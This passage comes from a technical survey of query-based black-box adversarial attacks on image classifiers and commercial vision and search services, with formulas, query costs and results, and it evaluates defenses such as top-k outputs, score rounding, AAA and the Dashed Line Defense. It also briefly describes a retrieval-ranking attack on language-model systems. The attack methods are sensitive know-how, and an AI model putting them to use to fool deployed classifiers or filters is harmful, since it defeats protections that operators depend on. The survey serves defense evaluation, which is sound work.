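With all the scores available, the attacker can start at the bagel photograph and raise piano's score directly. Ilyas and colleagues estimate the gradient of that score with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that tries to raise the average score over random noise around the picture. If $f_t(x)$ is the score of the target class, the estimate is

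$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[f_t(x+\sigma u_i)-f_t(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i ,$$

where the $u_i$ are random directions and $\sigma$ is 0.001. The attacker tests every direction both forwards and backwards, which makes the estimate less noisy. With 25 directions, one estimate takes 50 queries. The attacker then changes every pixel value by a small fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimate, and cuts off any change that exceeds the size limit.

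The partial-information attack uses the same estimate but approaches from the other side:

1. Take a photograph of a piano and limit every pixel value to within 0.5 of the bagel photograph. The service must still list "piano" for the result.
2. Estimate the gradient of piano's score and take a step that raises it.
3. Shrink the allowed distance by 0.001 and check that piano is still in the list. If it isn't, try a smaller step. If no step works, restore the previous distance and make the next reduction half as large.
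4. Repeat until the picture is within the size limit and piano is in first place.

Step 3 makes the picture look more like a bagel, which tends to lower piano's score, and step 2 raises the score again. The attacker can see piano's score as long as piano stays on the list. A longer list gives the attacker more freedom, because piano can temporarily drop to fifth place when k is 5 but must stay first when k is 1.

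### Using ranks in place of scores

In the label-only setting there is no score to raise, so Ilyas and colleagues build one from the ranks. They first give the picture a value of

$$R(x) = k - \text{rank of the target class},$$

which changes only when the target moves up or down a place. To get a value that changes gradually, they add small random changes to the picture, query each altered copy, and average the results:

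$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x+\mu\delta_i).$$

Each $\delta_i$ holds random numbers between −1 and 1, and $\mu$ sets the size of the changes.

Suppose the service returns a ranked top-5 list and the attacker queries 50 altered copies of a picture. Third place counts as 2 and fourth as 1, so if piano comes third in 30 copies and fourth in 20, the average is (30 × 2 + 20 × 1)/50 = 1.6. The attacker then changes the picture slightly and repeats the test. Piano now comes third in 40 copies and fourth in 10, which raises the average to (40 × 2 + 10 × 1)/50 = 1.8. The attacker has found a direction that improves piano's position, even though the picture itself may rank piano fourth both times. The attacker can therefore estimate a slope from ranks alone and use it in the partial-information attack in place of the score.

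This slope is noisy because two averages like these, each over 50 independent copies, typically differ by about 0.09 by chance. A difference of 0.2 is therefore informative, but a much smaller one would not be. The slope also disappears if piano has the same rank in all 50 copies, so the picture has to be close to a point where piano ties with a neighbouring class in the ranking.

For copies in which piano drops out of the list, the formula can use a rank one place below the last. With k = 1, the average is then the share of copies that the service labels "piano", up to a constant.

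### How many queries the three attacks needed

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. They used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with random target classes, but only 100 for the label-only attack. Both restricted attacks used k = 1, the strictest case. The table's last two columns are calculated from the attack settings and ignore the few queries spent on checks.

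| Service returns | Success rate | Median queries | Queries per gradient estimate | Estimates in a median attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | 50 | 231 |
| Top class with its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 50 | about 990 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | 2,500 | 1,080 |

Hiding all scores except the top one made the attack need about 4.3 times as many queries. Much of that increase comes from how slowly the attack shrinks the distance. It goes from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of at most 0.001, which takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries, however easy the image is to attack. A better schedule might need far fewer.

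Removing the last score multiplied the number of queries by another 54, but the attack took almost the same number of steps. Each step needed more queries because the attack replaces every score with an average of 50 labels, and one gradient estimate needs 50 of these averages.

That attack uses many more labels than it needs. Inception-v3's input images have 268,203 values, so by the earlier formula for exact scores, an estimate from 25 directions has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. An attacker who works directly at the boundary, as in HopSkipJump, can match this with about 39 labels, plus 28 queries for the binary search that finds the boundary, for a total of 67 queries per step instead of 2,500. If the number of steps stayed the same, the median would fall from 2.7 million queries to roughly 72,000. This estimate is rough because it assumes a flat boundary, but it shows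 that the 2.7 million queries reflect one early algorithm rather than a limit on what an attacker can learn from labels.

The published settings also have the same problem with ordinary image files as HopSkipJump. The random changes used for averaging are at most 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness step, so rounding pixel values to whole steps erases them.

### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for up to ten labels. This was harder than the laboratory test because the service had thousands of labels, with no public list of them, and the number it returned varied from picture to picture. Its scores also didn't add up to 1 and didn't seem to be probabilities.

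They chose a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski", among other things, and picked "dog" as the target, a label that wasn't in the list for the original picture. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like the skiers, but the service's top label for it was "dog", with a score of 91%. The L-infinity limit was 0.1, twice the limit in the laboratory test and equal to about 25 brightness steps. This single picture shows that a targeted attack can work on a commercial service that returns an incomplete list of scores, but it can't give a success rate.

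After "dog" and "dog like mammal", the list continued with "snow", "arctic", "winter" and "ice". These later labels were some evidence of a winter scene, but software that read only the first label would have missed them and filed the picture under dogs.

### When ignoring the score works better

Five years later, Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks and found only this one designed for top-k scores, although they consider such scores the most likely output of deployed services. They did not count *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018), which describes a top-k attack with a different aim. The attacker starts without a natural photograph and only wants the service to recognize some object with confidence. The attack lowers the score of the first label, such as "background", until that label drops out of the list, then picks a newly visible class and raises its score.

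To see whether better methods would help, Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, one of the strongest attacks that use all the scores. It adds a small square of noise at a random place in a picture and keeps the change if the scores move in the right direction. Their version starts from a picture of the target class, as Ilyas's attack does, and gradually brings it closer to the original picture.

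The NES attack starts shrinking the distance when its loss, the number it tries to reduce, passes a fixed threshold. The same rule made the Square Attack even less effective, so the researchers replaced the fixed threshold with one that starts at 1 and halves whenever ten attempts in a row fail to produce a useful change at a smaller distance.

They then compared three targeted attacks, each with a budget of 100,000 queries, on a service that returned the top class and its score. The adapted Square Attack did much better than the NES attack as the number of queries grew, making it the best known attack that used the score. But SignFlip, which used only the label, did better than both for most query counts.

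Suya and colleagues report a success rate of over 30% for their adapted attack, compared with 20% for the best label-only attack within 10,000 queries. If both figures are for the same budget, the score helped when queries were scarce, and SignFlip did better only with more queries.

An attacker can always ignore the score, so SignFlip leads because the score-based attacks are weak, not because the output is safer. One reason may be that, near a flat boundary, exact scores reduce the number of directions an attacker needs by a factor of only about 1.57, and a better search method can outweigh that advantage.

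An operator testing a top-k output has to include attacks that use less information than the output provides. Suppose a company returns the top class with its score, tests this format with the NES attack and finds that few targeted attacks succeed. SignFlip, which uses only the class name, could succeed much more often against the same service, so the company can't conclude from the NES test alone that the score is harmless or that this format is safer than a hard label. It should judge the format by the most successful attack, whichever parts of the response that attack uses. Suya and colleagues also advise researchers to compare new attacks with ones that use only part of the available information.

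### Adding scores to a label-only attack

Suya and colleagues suggested adding scores to label-only attacks, but their first experiments indicated that this would not be simple. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has since done it for services that return all scores. The attack follows the boundary along a semicircle, like the label-only attack CGBA, but it estimates the boundary's direction from score differences and also uses scores to find a better starting point on the boundary.

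The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the Square Attack for comparison. The L2 limits of 2 and 4 are equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 1.3 and 2.6 brightness steps.

| Goal and L2 limit | Queries | Square Attack | GSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 2 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Untargeted, 2 | 10,000 | 85.6% | 94.6% |
| Targeted, 4 | 10,000 | 35.5% | 71.6% |
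| Targeted, 4 | 20,000 | 55.5% | 92.2% |
| Targeted, 4 | 40,000 | 79.6% | 98.6% |

HopSkipJump's median distance in targeted attacks on the same type of network was 10.95 after 20,000 queries, while GSBA got within a distance of 4 for more than 90% of photographs. GSBA's use of scores explains only part of that gap, because GSBA also draws its random directions from low-frequency patterns and HopSkipJump does not.

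A top-k list would block the first stage of a targeted GSBA attack, which starts from the original photograph and raises the target class's score, because a short list doesn't include that score. The later steps take place at the boundary of the target region, where the target class ranks first or second, so a list with two scores would usually be enough for them. An attacker could therefore start from a picture of the target class, as Ilyas's attack does, and continue with GSBA's estimates. Reza and colleagues tested GSBA only with all scores available, so how well this combination would work is unknown, but the weak top-k attacks of 2023 may not be the best an attacker can do.

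The classes shown in a top-k list also tend to be the easiest targets. On a 20-class network, with an L2 limit of 4 and 10,000 queries, GSBA succeeded for 81% of photographs when the target was the highest-scoring wrong class, 41% when it was chosen at random, and 15% when it was the lowest-scoring class. An attacker willing to target a class already in the list can see its score from the start and doesn't need a picture of that class.

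The K in the attack's name is the number of top labels the attacker tries to change, not the number the service returns. GSBA can target the top label alone or the first two, three or four. In targeted attacks with a limit of 4 and 20,000 queries, the success rate fell from 92.2% for one label to 75.6% for two, 55.5% for three and 39.2% for four. The rate fell more slowly in untargeted attacks, which only had to push the correct class out of the first K places. With a limit of 2 and 10,000 queries, it fell from 94.6% for the first place to 72.3% for the first four.

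So a filter that blocks a picture when "bagel" is among the top four labels is harder to evade than one that checks only the top label. The attacker in these tests could see every score, so this protection doesn't depend on hiding any of them. The filter would also block more harmless pictures, because many pictures of other food have "bagel" among their top four labels.

### Ranked lists in search engines

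Ilyas and colleagues tested their rank-based attack only with k = 1, where there are no lower ranks to use. Image search provides better evidence about longer ranked lists, because the customer submits a picture and receives others in order of similarity, usually without scores.

In *QAIR*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked such systems, trying to remove all of the first 16 results. QAIR measures how much of the list has changed, giving more weight to results near the top, whereas a label-only attack can check only whether any of the original results remain.

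Suppose a search returns only three pictures, A, B and C, in that order. QAIR's formula gives the three positions weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For each original picture still in the list, it multiplies the weight of the picture's old position by the weight of its new one, then adds up the products. The unchanged list scores 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If A and B swap places, the score falls to 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so the attacker can see progress before any picture drops out of the list.

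The table compares the success rates of QAIR and label-only attacks at an L-infinity limit of 0.05, with the average number of queries over all attempts in brackets. QAIR could make up to 200 queries per picture, and the other attacks could make up to 10,000. "Counting" means the attack uses only the number of original results that remain.

| Attack | Products | Clothes | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
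| OPT | 28.8% (7,931) | 94.8% (3,017) | 4% (9,708) |
| Sign-OPT | 37.2% (6,746) | 49.2% (5,564) | 0% (8,833) |
| HopSkipJump | 42.0% (5,888) | 47.2% (5,379) | 0% (10,000) |
| QAIR, counting, random directions | 48.0% (113) | 31.0% (147) | 1% (199) |
| QAIR, counting, surrogate | 83.6% (51) | 84.4% (50) | 37% (142) |
| QAIR, ranks, surrogate | 90.4% (35) | 91.6% (35) | 69% (93) |

Much of QAIR's speed comes from a surrogate model trained on lists that the target returned. Training took 1,111 queries, which the attacker can spread over many pictures. But even with random directions and simple counting, QAIR succeeded on 48.0% of product photographs within 200 queries, more than any label-only attack managed with 10,000. Using the ranks as well helped most on the bird photographs, where it raised the success rate from 37% to 69%. On Bing Visual Search, the full attack succeeded for 98% of 1,000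 ImageNet photographs, with 33 queries on average.

These figures don't carry over directly to classifiers. A large collection contains many pictures that are almost equally similar to the one submitted, so small changes easily reorder the results. In the bagel example, the gap between first and second place is almost 0.4, and a small change doesn't affect the top of the list. Ranks should help an attacker most when other classes in the list have scores close to the target class's.

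Attackers can also exploit the order of the returned results. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack meant to make a shopping service show chosen products in a chosen order. The researchers give each pair of products +1 if it appears in the chosen order and −1 if it is reversed or either product is missing, then average these values. With three products, two correct pairs and one wrong pair give 1/3. An attacker can use NES to raise this average even though the service reveals no scores. A shorter list makes the search harder, because more pairs stay at −1 whatever the attacker tries. The researchers demonstrated the attack on JD SnapShop, the image search of a large online retailer.

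The same approach works on text. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) describes an attack on systems that look up passages for a language model to use in its answers. The attacker replaces words in a question with synonyms and checks where the original passages now rank in the results. Each passage adds k − rank + 1 to a weighted total, or zero if it has left the list, which is nearly the same formula as in Ilyas's attack. The attacker keeps a replacement if it lowers the total and the question still has a similar meaning.

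## Rounding the confidence scores

With rounding, the service reports a score for every class, but only to a fixed number of decimals. A top-k list instead drops most classes and can still give exact scores for the rest. How much rounding hinders an attacker depends mainly on how much one query can change a score relative to the rounding step.

### A staircase in place of a slope

A service that rounds to $k$ decimals turns a true score $s$ into

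$$R(s) = h\left\lfloor \frac{s}{h} + \frac12 \right\rfloor, \qquad h = 10^{-k},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. As $s$ rises steadily, $R(s)$ stays flat and then jumps by $h$, like a staircase. With two decimals, the jumps come at thresholds such as 0.605 and 0.615.

The very small change to the bagel photograph lowered bagel's score from 0.61374 to 0.61302, and both round to 0.61. Lowering the reported score to 0.60 would take 13 changes of that size, which would move the photograph about 4% of the way to the decision boundary. If the service rounds to one decimal, the reported scores stay the same for about 70 changes, a fifth of the way to the boundary. Pretzel's score then passes 0.25, and the service reports it as 0.3 instead of 0.2.

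Rounded scores don't change between thresholds, so an attacker who estimates the gradient from score differences gets zero. A random search gets only ties there, and its progress depends on whether it accepts them. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that keeps a new picture only if its margin is strictly lower, so the picture stays the same until a single change crosses a threshold. The version in *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) also accepts ties, so the picture can keep changing while the rounded margin stays the same, until a change happens to lower it.

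Rounding greatly slows an attacker who keeps making small random changes. Suppose each try moves the score up or down by 0.0007 with equal chance, and the attacker wants to lower it by 0.1. With full scores, the attacker keeps every downward move and needs about 290 tries. With scores rounded to two decimals, the underlying score has to cross ten steps of 0.01 by a random walk, which takes about 2,100 tries. With one decimal, it has to cross a single step of 0.1, which takes about 20,600 tries.

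With two classes, a visible change in the reported score is always in the same direction as the true change, because the reported score never rises when the true score falls. With more classes, the margin between two rounded scores can grow while the true margin shrinks. If the score for bagel rises from 0.6149 to 0.6151 and the score for pretzel rises from 0.2160 to 0.2200, the true margin shrinks from 0.3989 to 0.3951, but the reported margin grows from 0.39 to 0.40.

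### Why confident predictions give no signal

For a classifier with two classes, the score $p$ of the predicted class depends on its log-odds margin $z$:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Like the ordinary margin, $z$ is zero at the decision boundary, but it has no upper limit. The service reports a score of 1 when $p$ is within half a rounding step of 1. With two decimals, this starts at $p = 0.995$, where $z = \ln 199 = 5.29$. The last column of the table shows the fraction of the log-odds distance to the boundary that a picture starting at $z = 10$ has to cover before its reported score changes.

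| Decimals | Score reported as 1 from | Log-odds margin | Thresholds before the decision boundary | Hidden part of the way from $z = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 5 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.995 | 5.29 | 50 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.9995 | 7.60 | 500 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.999995 | 12.21 | 50,000 | 2% |

At $z = 10$ the true score is 0.99995. An attacker who sees two decimals gets "1.00" for this picture and for everything near it, so neither score differences nor a random search shows which way to change the picture. The rounded score gradually reveals more as the picture approaches the decision boundary. A score of 0.99 covers log-odds from 5.29 down to 4.18, while each rounded score next to the boundary covers a range only 0.04 wide.

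Rounding therefore hides the most when a classifier is very confident, and operators sometimes correct excessive confidence. Chen and colleagues describe temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant so that, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. With a constant of 2, the picture at $z = 10$ moves to $z = 5$, and the service reports 0.99. The correction makes the scores more reliable, but it also moves this picture out of the flat region that hid its score.

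The defense also depends on the service fixing the number of decimals rather than the number of significant digits. At $z = 10$ the losing class has a score of 0.0000454. Rounded to two decimals, this becomes 0.00, but rounded to two significant digits it becomes 0.000045, and an attacker can follow that number as it grows. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) reported that BigML gave scores to five decimals and Amazon to 16 significant digits.

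In a classifier with many classes, rounding works much like a top-k list. At most 200 classes can have a score of 0.005 or more, so with two decimals at least 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes show a score of 0.00. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) reports that the average score of the classes below the top one was 0.001 on a CIFAR-10 network and 0.0003 on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. So a targeted attacker who starts from the original photograph will usually see 0.00 for the target class, and will do better to start from a picture of that class, as with a top-k list.

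### Larger steps and averages

Score-based attacks normally test very small changes to the input. In Aithal and Li's measurements, a typical test step changed a score by an average of 0.0002 on the CIFAR-10 network and 0.00000005 on Inception-v3. Scores rounded to two decimals can only change in steps of 0.01, which is 50 times the first figure and 200,000 times the second. If an attacker doesn't adapt the attack to rounded scores, nearly every score difference it measures will be zero.

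The attacker can choose larger test steps, however. Let $a$ be the typical change in score (its standard deviation) that a random test step produces. Rounding adds an error with a variance of about $h^2/12$ to responses that already vary by $a^2$. If the score changes linearly over the step, the attacker needs

$$1 + \frac{h^2}{12a^2}$$

times as many directions as with exact scores for an equally good gradient estimate. This holds once $a$ is at least half a stair. At half a stair the factor is 1.33, and at a full stair it is 1.08. Under similar assumptions, an attacker at the decision boundary who sees only labels needs 1.57 times as many directions. So if steps of a suitable size are possible, rounding costs the attacker less per estimate than hiding the scores altogether.

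With rounding to two decimals, half the gap between adjacent scores is 0.005, about seven times the effect of the very small change on the bagel photograph's score. On other pictures, the step needed to change the rounded score may be too large for the score to change linearly, and Aithal and Li warn that large steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. For classes with scores far below 0.005, there may be no suitable step.

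Averaging works for the same reason. Suppose the attacker adds random noise to copies of a picture so that bagel's true score varies by about 0.005 from copy to copy. The classifier returns 0.60 for some copies, 0.61 for some and 0.62 for others. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the average of these rounded scores over very many copies is within 0.00003 of the true average. Audio engineers also add noise before rounding, which they call dither. The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues already uses an average over random noise, including when it works with ranked labels. An attacker facing rounded scores would mainly need to raise the attack's noise setting from the published 0.001.

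To reliably detect the drop of 0.00072 in bagel's score this way, the attacker would need about 500 noisy copies of each of the two nearly identical pictures. NES avoids most of these queries because every noisy copy also tests a new direction.

The fastest attacks may work against rounded scores without any adjustment. Chen and colleagues report that existing score-based attacks can halve a classifier's accuracy within 100 queries on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. If a margin close to 1 disappears in 100 queries, it falls by an average of 0.01 per query, which is one full step when scores are rounded to two decimals. Many of the useful changes would then be visible even after rounding. These attacks still have trouble with images that the classifier labels very confidently, because the rounded score may not change until the search is well under way.

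### Each threshold as a boundary

The label-based estimator in HopSkipJump needs only a yes-or-no answer that changes across some surface. Normally the attacker asks whether the label is still "bagel". With rounded scores, the attacker can also ask whether the service still reports 1.00 for bagel, and this answer changes where the true score is 0.995. None of the attacks discussed so far uses rounding thresholds in this way, so the argument below relies on how the estimator works, without experimental evidence.

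The attacker would first run a binary search between the photograph, which returns 1.00, and a picture with a lower bagel score, such as random noise. The search finds a point where the returned score changes from 1.00 to 0.99. The attacker would then apply HopSkipJump's estimator to slightly altered copies of that point to estimate the direction in which the bagel score falls fastest. After moving in that direction, the attacker would repeat the procedure at a lower threshold, until the label changes.

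If the test steps are small, the classifier returns one of two rounded scores for each copy, and the estimate needs 1.57 times as many directions as with exact scores, the same factor as at the decision boundary. Larger steps cross several rounding thresholds, and the extra values reduce the number of additional directions needed. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers are partly random, reports that HopSkipJump's performance on ordinary networks is largely independent of the radius within which it tests copies. This gives some reason to expect that step size won't be critical.

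These extra boundaries lie closer to the photograph, so the attacker could skip much of the long search back towards it that a label-only attack needs. With two decimals, a picture at $z = 10$ reaches the first threshold 47% of the way to the decision boundary, so the attacker can start estimating directions much earlier. But if the surfaces between the first threshold and the decision boundary curve, the direction at the threshold may be a poor guide to the nearest part of the decision boundary. Only experiments could show how often this happens.

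If the thresholds turn out to be useless, the attacker can still ignore the scores and attack the decision boundary. This limits what rounding can achieve, because a label-only attack such as RayS would get the same results however many decimals the classifier reported.

### A single experiment, with puzzling results

Few studies have measured how well score-based attacks work on coarsened scores. Aithal and Li tested this in a side experiment to their work on adding noise. They reduced the outputs of two small networks from 32 bits to 8, 4 and 2 bits, and ran ZOO and its faster successor, AutoZOOM, two targeted attacks that estimate gradients from score differences. In their main experiments, they ran both attacks for up to 100,000 iterations. They state no separate limit on perturbation size for this test, but they used the attacks' original code, which includes L2 thresholds. The table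 gives the success rates.

| Dataset and attack | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ZOO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ZOO | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 99.89% | 99.89% | 99.89% | 99.89% |

A score rounded to two decimals can take 101 values, and one rounded to one decimal can take 11. Scores of 8, 4 and 2 bits can take 256, 16 and 4 values. The test therefore includes coarser outputs than an operator would normally choose, and it appears to show that rounding gives no protection.

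But these figures are hard to explain. If the four values of a 2-bit output are evenly spaced, they are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the service reports 0 for the target class until its true score reaches 0.17. An attack that starts from the original picture should get no signal from that class for a long time, yet AutoZOOM's success rate did not change by even 0.01 percentage points. The paper doesn't specify how the values were spaced. It calls the coarsened outputs "logits", a word it also uses for probabilities, so the researchers may have coarsened the network's raw outputs, which do not saturate in the same way.

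Aithal and Li also offer a proof that coarsening cannot stop such attacks. They concede that coarsening often produces an estimate of zero in attacks that use only the target's score, but argue that attacks comparing the target with the leading class still work. Their proof treats the rounding error as noise and takes it as the true score minus the reported one, although their own definition of noise requires the opposite sign. With the correct sign, the error exactly cancels the target's contribution to the estimate whenever its reported score stays the same. This is the same zero difference that the staircase produces, so the proof doesn't support their claim.

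None of the studies discussed here reports a success rate for score-based attacks on a classifier that rounds its scores to one, two or three decimals. An operator who needs that rate for a particular classifier will have to measure it.

### Rounding as a defense against copying

Better evidence exists for a different threat. Tramèr and colleagues studied attackers who copy a model by querying it, and they tested rounding as a countermeasure, crediting the idea to an earlier paper. Some of their attacks solve equations. In logistic regression, a simple two-class model, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the input's features:

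$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b.$$

Each query that returns a score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and $b$, so an attacker can recover the whole model with $d+1$ queries for $d$ features. Rounding makes each equation slightly wrong. For example, reporting a score of 0.7342 as 0.73 shifts the log-odds from 1.016 to 0.995, an error of about 2%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax models, which extend logistic regression to more than two classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on copies made by solving equations built from the scores. Rounding to three or two decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far more accurate than copies made from labels alone. With about 100 times as many queries as equation solving needed, labels alone also produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

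The result was different for decision trees, where the attacker uses the exact score to recognize which leaf an input has reached. Rounding gives different leaves the same score. For most of the classification trees tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. For two other trees, rounding did not weaken the attack until the scores had only two decimals.

*ES Attack* (2020) reports later copying experiments in which rounding the scores to two decimals did not weaken any of the attacks tested. The best accuracy of the copies rose by 0.55% on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack but did not stop it.

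These results don't apply to attackers searching for adversarial examples, who use the scores differently. An attacker copying a model can query inputs that are far apart and use the value of each score. Rounding to two decimals changes a score by at most 0.005, which matters little when the score is 0.73. An attacker searching for an adversarial example compares neighbouring inputs and uses the difference between their scores. In the bagel example this difference is 0.00072, so the rounding error can be seven times as large. Rounding to two decimals may therefore disrupt a search that relies on small steps, even if it does almost nothing to prevent copying.

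Rounding may protect a decision tree from being copied, but it doesn't move the tree's decision boundaries, so an attacker can still search for adversarial examples using only the predicted labels. The OPT attack found adversarial examples for a set of boosted trees this way.

Copying can still affect the risk from adversarial examples indirectly, because an attacker can use the copied model as a surrogate to craft them. If rounded scores still allow a good copy, the attacker can get exact scores and gradients from it without a query limit. OWASP similarly recommends reducing output information unless the attacker can use the same or a similar model for the attack.

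## Disguising the scores or randomizing the answer

Rounding hides small changes in the scores. Some defenses instead make the scores change in misleading ways. Others add random noise, so the same picture can get different answers. Defenses that only disguise the scores leave every predicted label unchanged, so every adversarial example still fools the classifier. Noise can change the label, so it may help against label-only attacks, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

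### Making progress look like a setback

Chen and colleagues designed Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) to mislead the usual search loop, in which the attacker keeps a change if it lowers the margin. AAA works on a network's raw outputs, before the network turns them into probabilities, so the margin $L$ is the difference between the two highest raw outputs. For the bagel photograph, this is ln(0.61374/0.21852) = 1.03. At a margin of 6, the top class is about 400 times as probable as the runner-up.

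AAA divides the range of margins into intervals of length $\tau = 6$. The simpler version, AAA-linear, reverses the order within each interval by reporting

$$D_{\text{linear}}(L) = 2\tau\left\lfloor \frac{L}{\tau}\right\rfloor + \tau - L .$$

A true margin of 5 is reported as 1, and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who has lowered the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. The reported margin stays positive, so the top class doesn't change.

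AAA-linear has a sudden jump between intervals, which could give the defense away. AAA-sine replaces the jumps with a smooth wave. With the published settings its formula simplifies to

$$D_{\text{sine}}(L) = L + 0.7\,\tau\,\sin\frac{2\pi L}{\tau}.$$

For each query, the service adjusts the raw outputs until they roughly match the chosen margin and a confidence corrected by temperature scaling. Chen and colleagues report that AAA makes the confidence scores more accurate on average. They compare it with a network with uncorrected scores, so the improvement may come from the temperature scaling rather than the disguise.

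The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly before and after a Square Attack of 2,500 queries. The L-infinity limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.1% | 77.1% | 9.3% |
| Random input noise | 91.1% | 49.2% | 75.3% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 67.4% | 66.3% | 51.1% |
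| AAA-linear | 94.8% | 80.6% | 77.2% | 62.5% |

AAA-linear kept the most accuracy under attack and cost nothing on ordinary pictures. But the attacker in this test believed the reported scores.

### Alternating between minimizing and maximizing

Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that took the defense into account. When the attacker searched in the opposite direction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.4% to 57.3% with AAA-linear, but only from 78.3% to 76.4% with AAA-sine. These tests stopped after 100 queries, though.

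Fu and colleagues found a better tactic, in which the attacker minimizes the reported margin until 23 tries in a row bring no improvement, then maximizes it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating between the two.

The formula for AAA-sine shows why this works. As the true margin falls from 6 to 4.3, the reported margin falls from 6 to 0.2. It then rises to 5.8 as the true margin falls to 1.7, and drops to zero at the decision boundary. An attacker who only minimizes the reported margin gets stuck at a true margin of 4.3. Maximizing from there can bring the true margin down to 1.7, and minimizing again leads to the boundary. The attacker doesn't need to know the turning points in advance, because the search stops making progress when it reaches one. Maximizing from 4.3 can also raise the true margin to 7.7, so some searches still go wrong.

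Fu and colleagues tested this on RegNet-Y, a convolutional network, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Alternating between maximizing and minimizing reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine, and from 79.9% to 17.5% with AAA-linear. Accuracy probably falls further with AAA-linear because maximizing always leads in the right direction within an interval, and minimizing then moves the picture across the jump into the next interval.

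### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth curve will always have stretches that an attacker can follow in one direction or the other. Their own defense, the Dashed Line Defense (DLD), jumps between two lines instead. Let $b = \tau\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor$ be the lower end of the interval that contains the true margin. DLD reports

$$D_{\text{DLD}}(L) = \begin{cases} b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b) & \text{on the upper line} \\ b + h\tau - h(L-b) & \text{on the lower line.}\end{cases}$$

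In the experiments, $\tau$ is 6 and $h$ is 0.3. Each interval is divided into 50 strips that alternate between the upper and lower lines, so a change of 0.12 in the true margin is enough to switch lines. The next table applies the three formulas to a picture as it moves toward the decision boundary.

| True margin | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.50 | 3.40 | 0.15 |
| 5.3 | 0.70 | 2.49 | 5.51 |
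| 4.5 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.90 |
| 1.5 | 4.50 | 5.70 | 2.85 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 2.60 | 2.15 |

Suppose an attacker trying to minimize the reported margin reaches a true margin of 5.5, which DLD reports as 0.15. Every smaller true margin is reported as a higher value, so the attacker rejects any step toward the boundary that doesn't cross it. An attacker trying to maximize the reported margin can get stuck in a similar way on the upper line. At a true margin of 5.3, reported as 5.51, every smaller true margin is reported as a lower value, so the attacker rejects it.

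For a version that picks the line at random, Fu and colleagues prove that an attacker who only minimizes succeeds with a probability of at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor},$$

where $p$ is the chance of the upper line and $\epsilon$ limits how much one step can change the true margin. With $p = 0.5$, $\tau = 6$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this is about 1 in 2,000, however many queries the attacker makes. The proof assumes a starting margin of at least $\tau$, so it doesn't cover the bagel photograph, whose margin is 1.03.

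The experiments included two more tactics. One accepts half of all changes that look worse, and the other, simulated annealing, accepts them with a probability that falls over time. The table shows RegNet-Y's remaining accuracy.

| Attacker's tactic | No defense | Random input noise | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize | 3.1% | 53.8% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Accept half of worse changes | 32.4% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
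| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |
| Alternate | 6.9% | 58.2% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |

DLD's worst-case accuracy, 66.3%, is the highest among the defenses. But that figure comes from simulated annealing, which leaves even the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, so the attack is a poor test of how much protection DLD gives.

### Recovering the true margin

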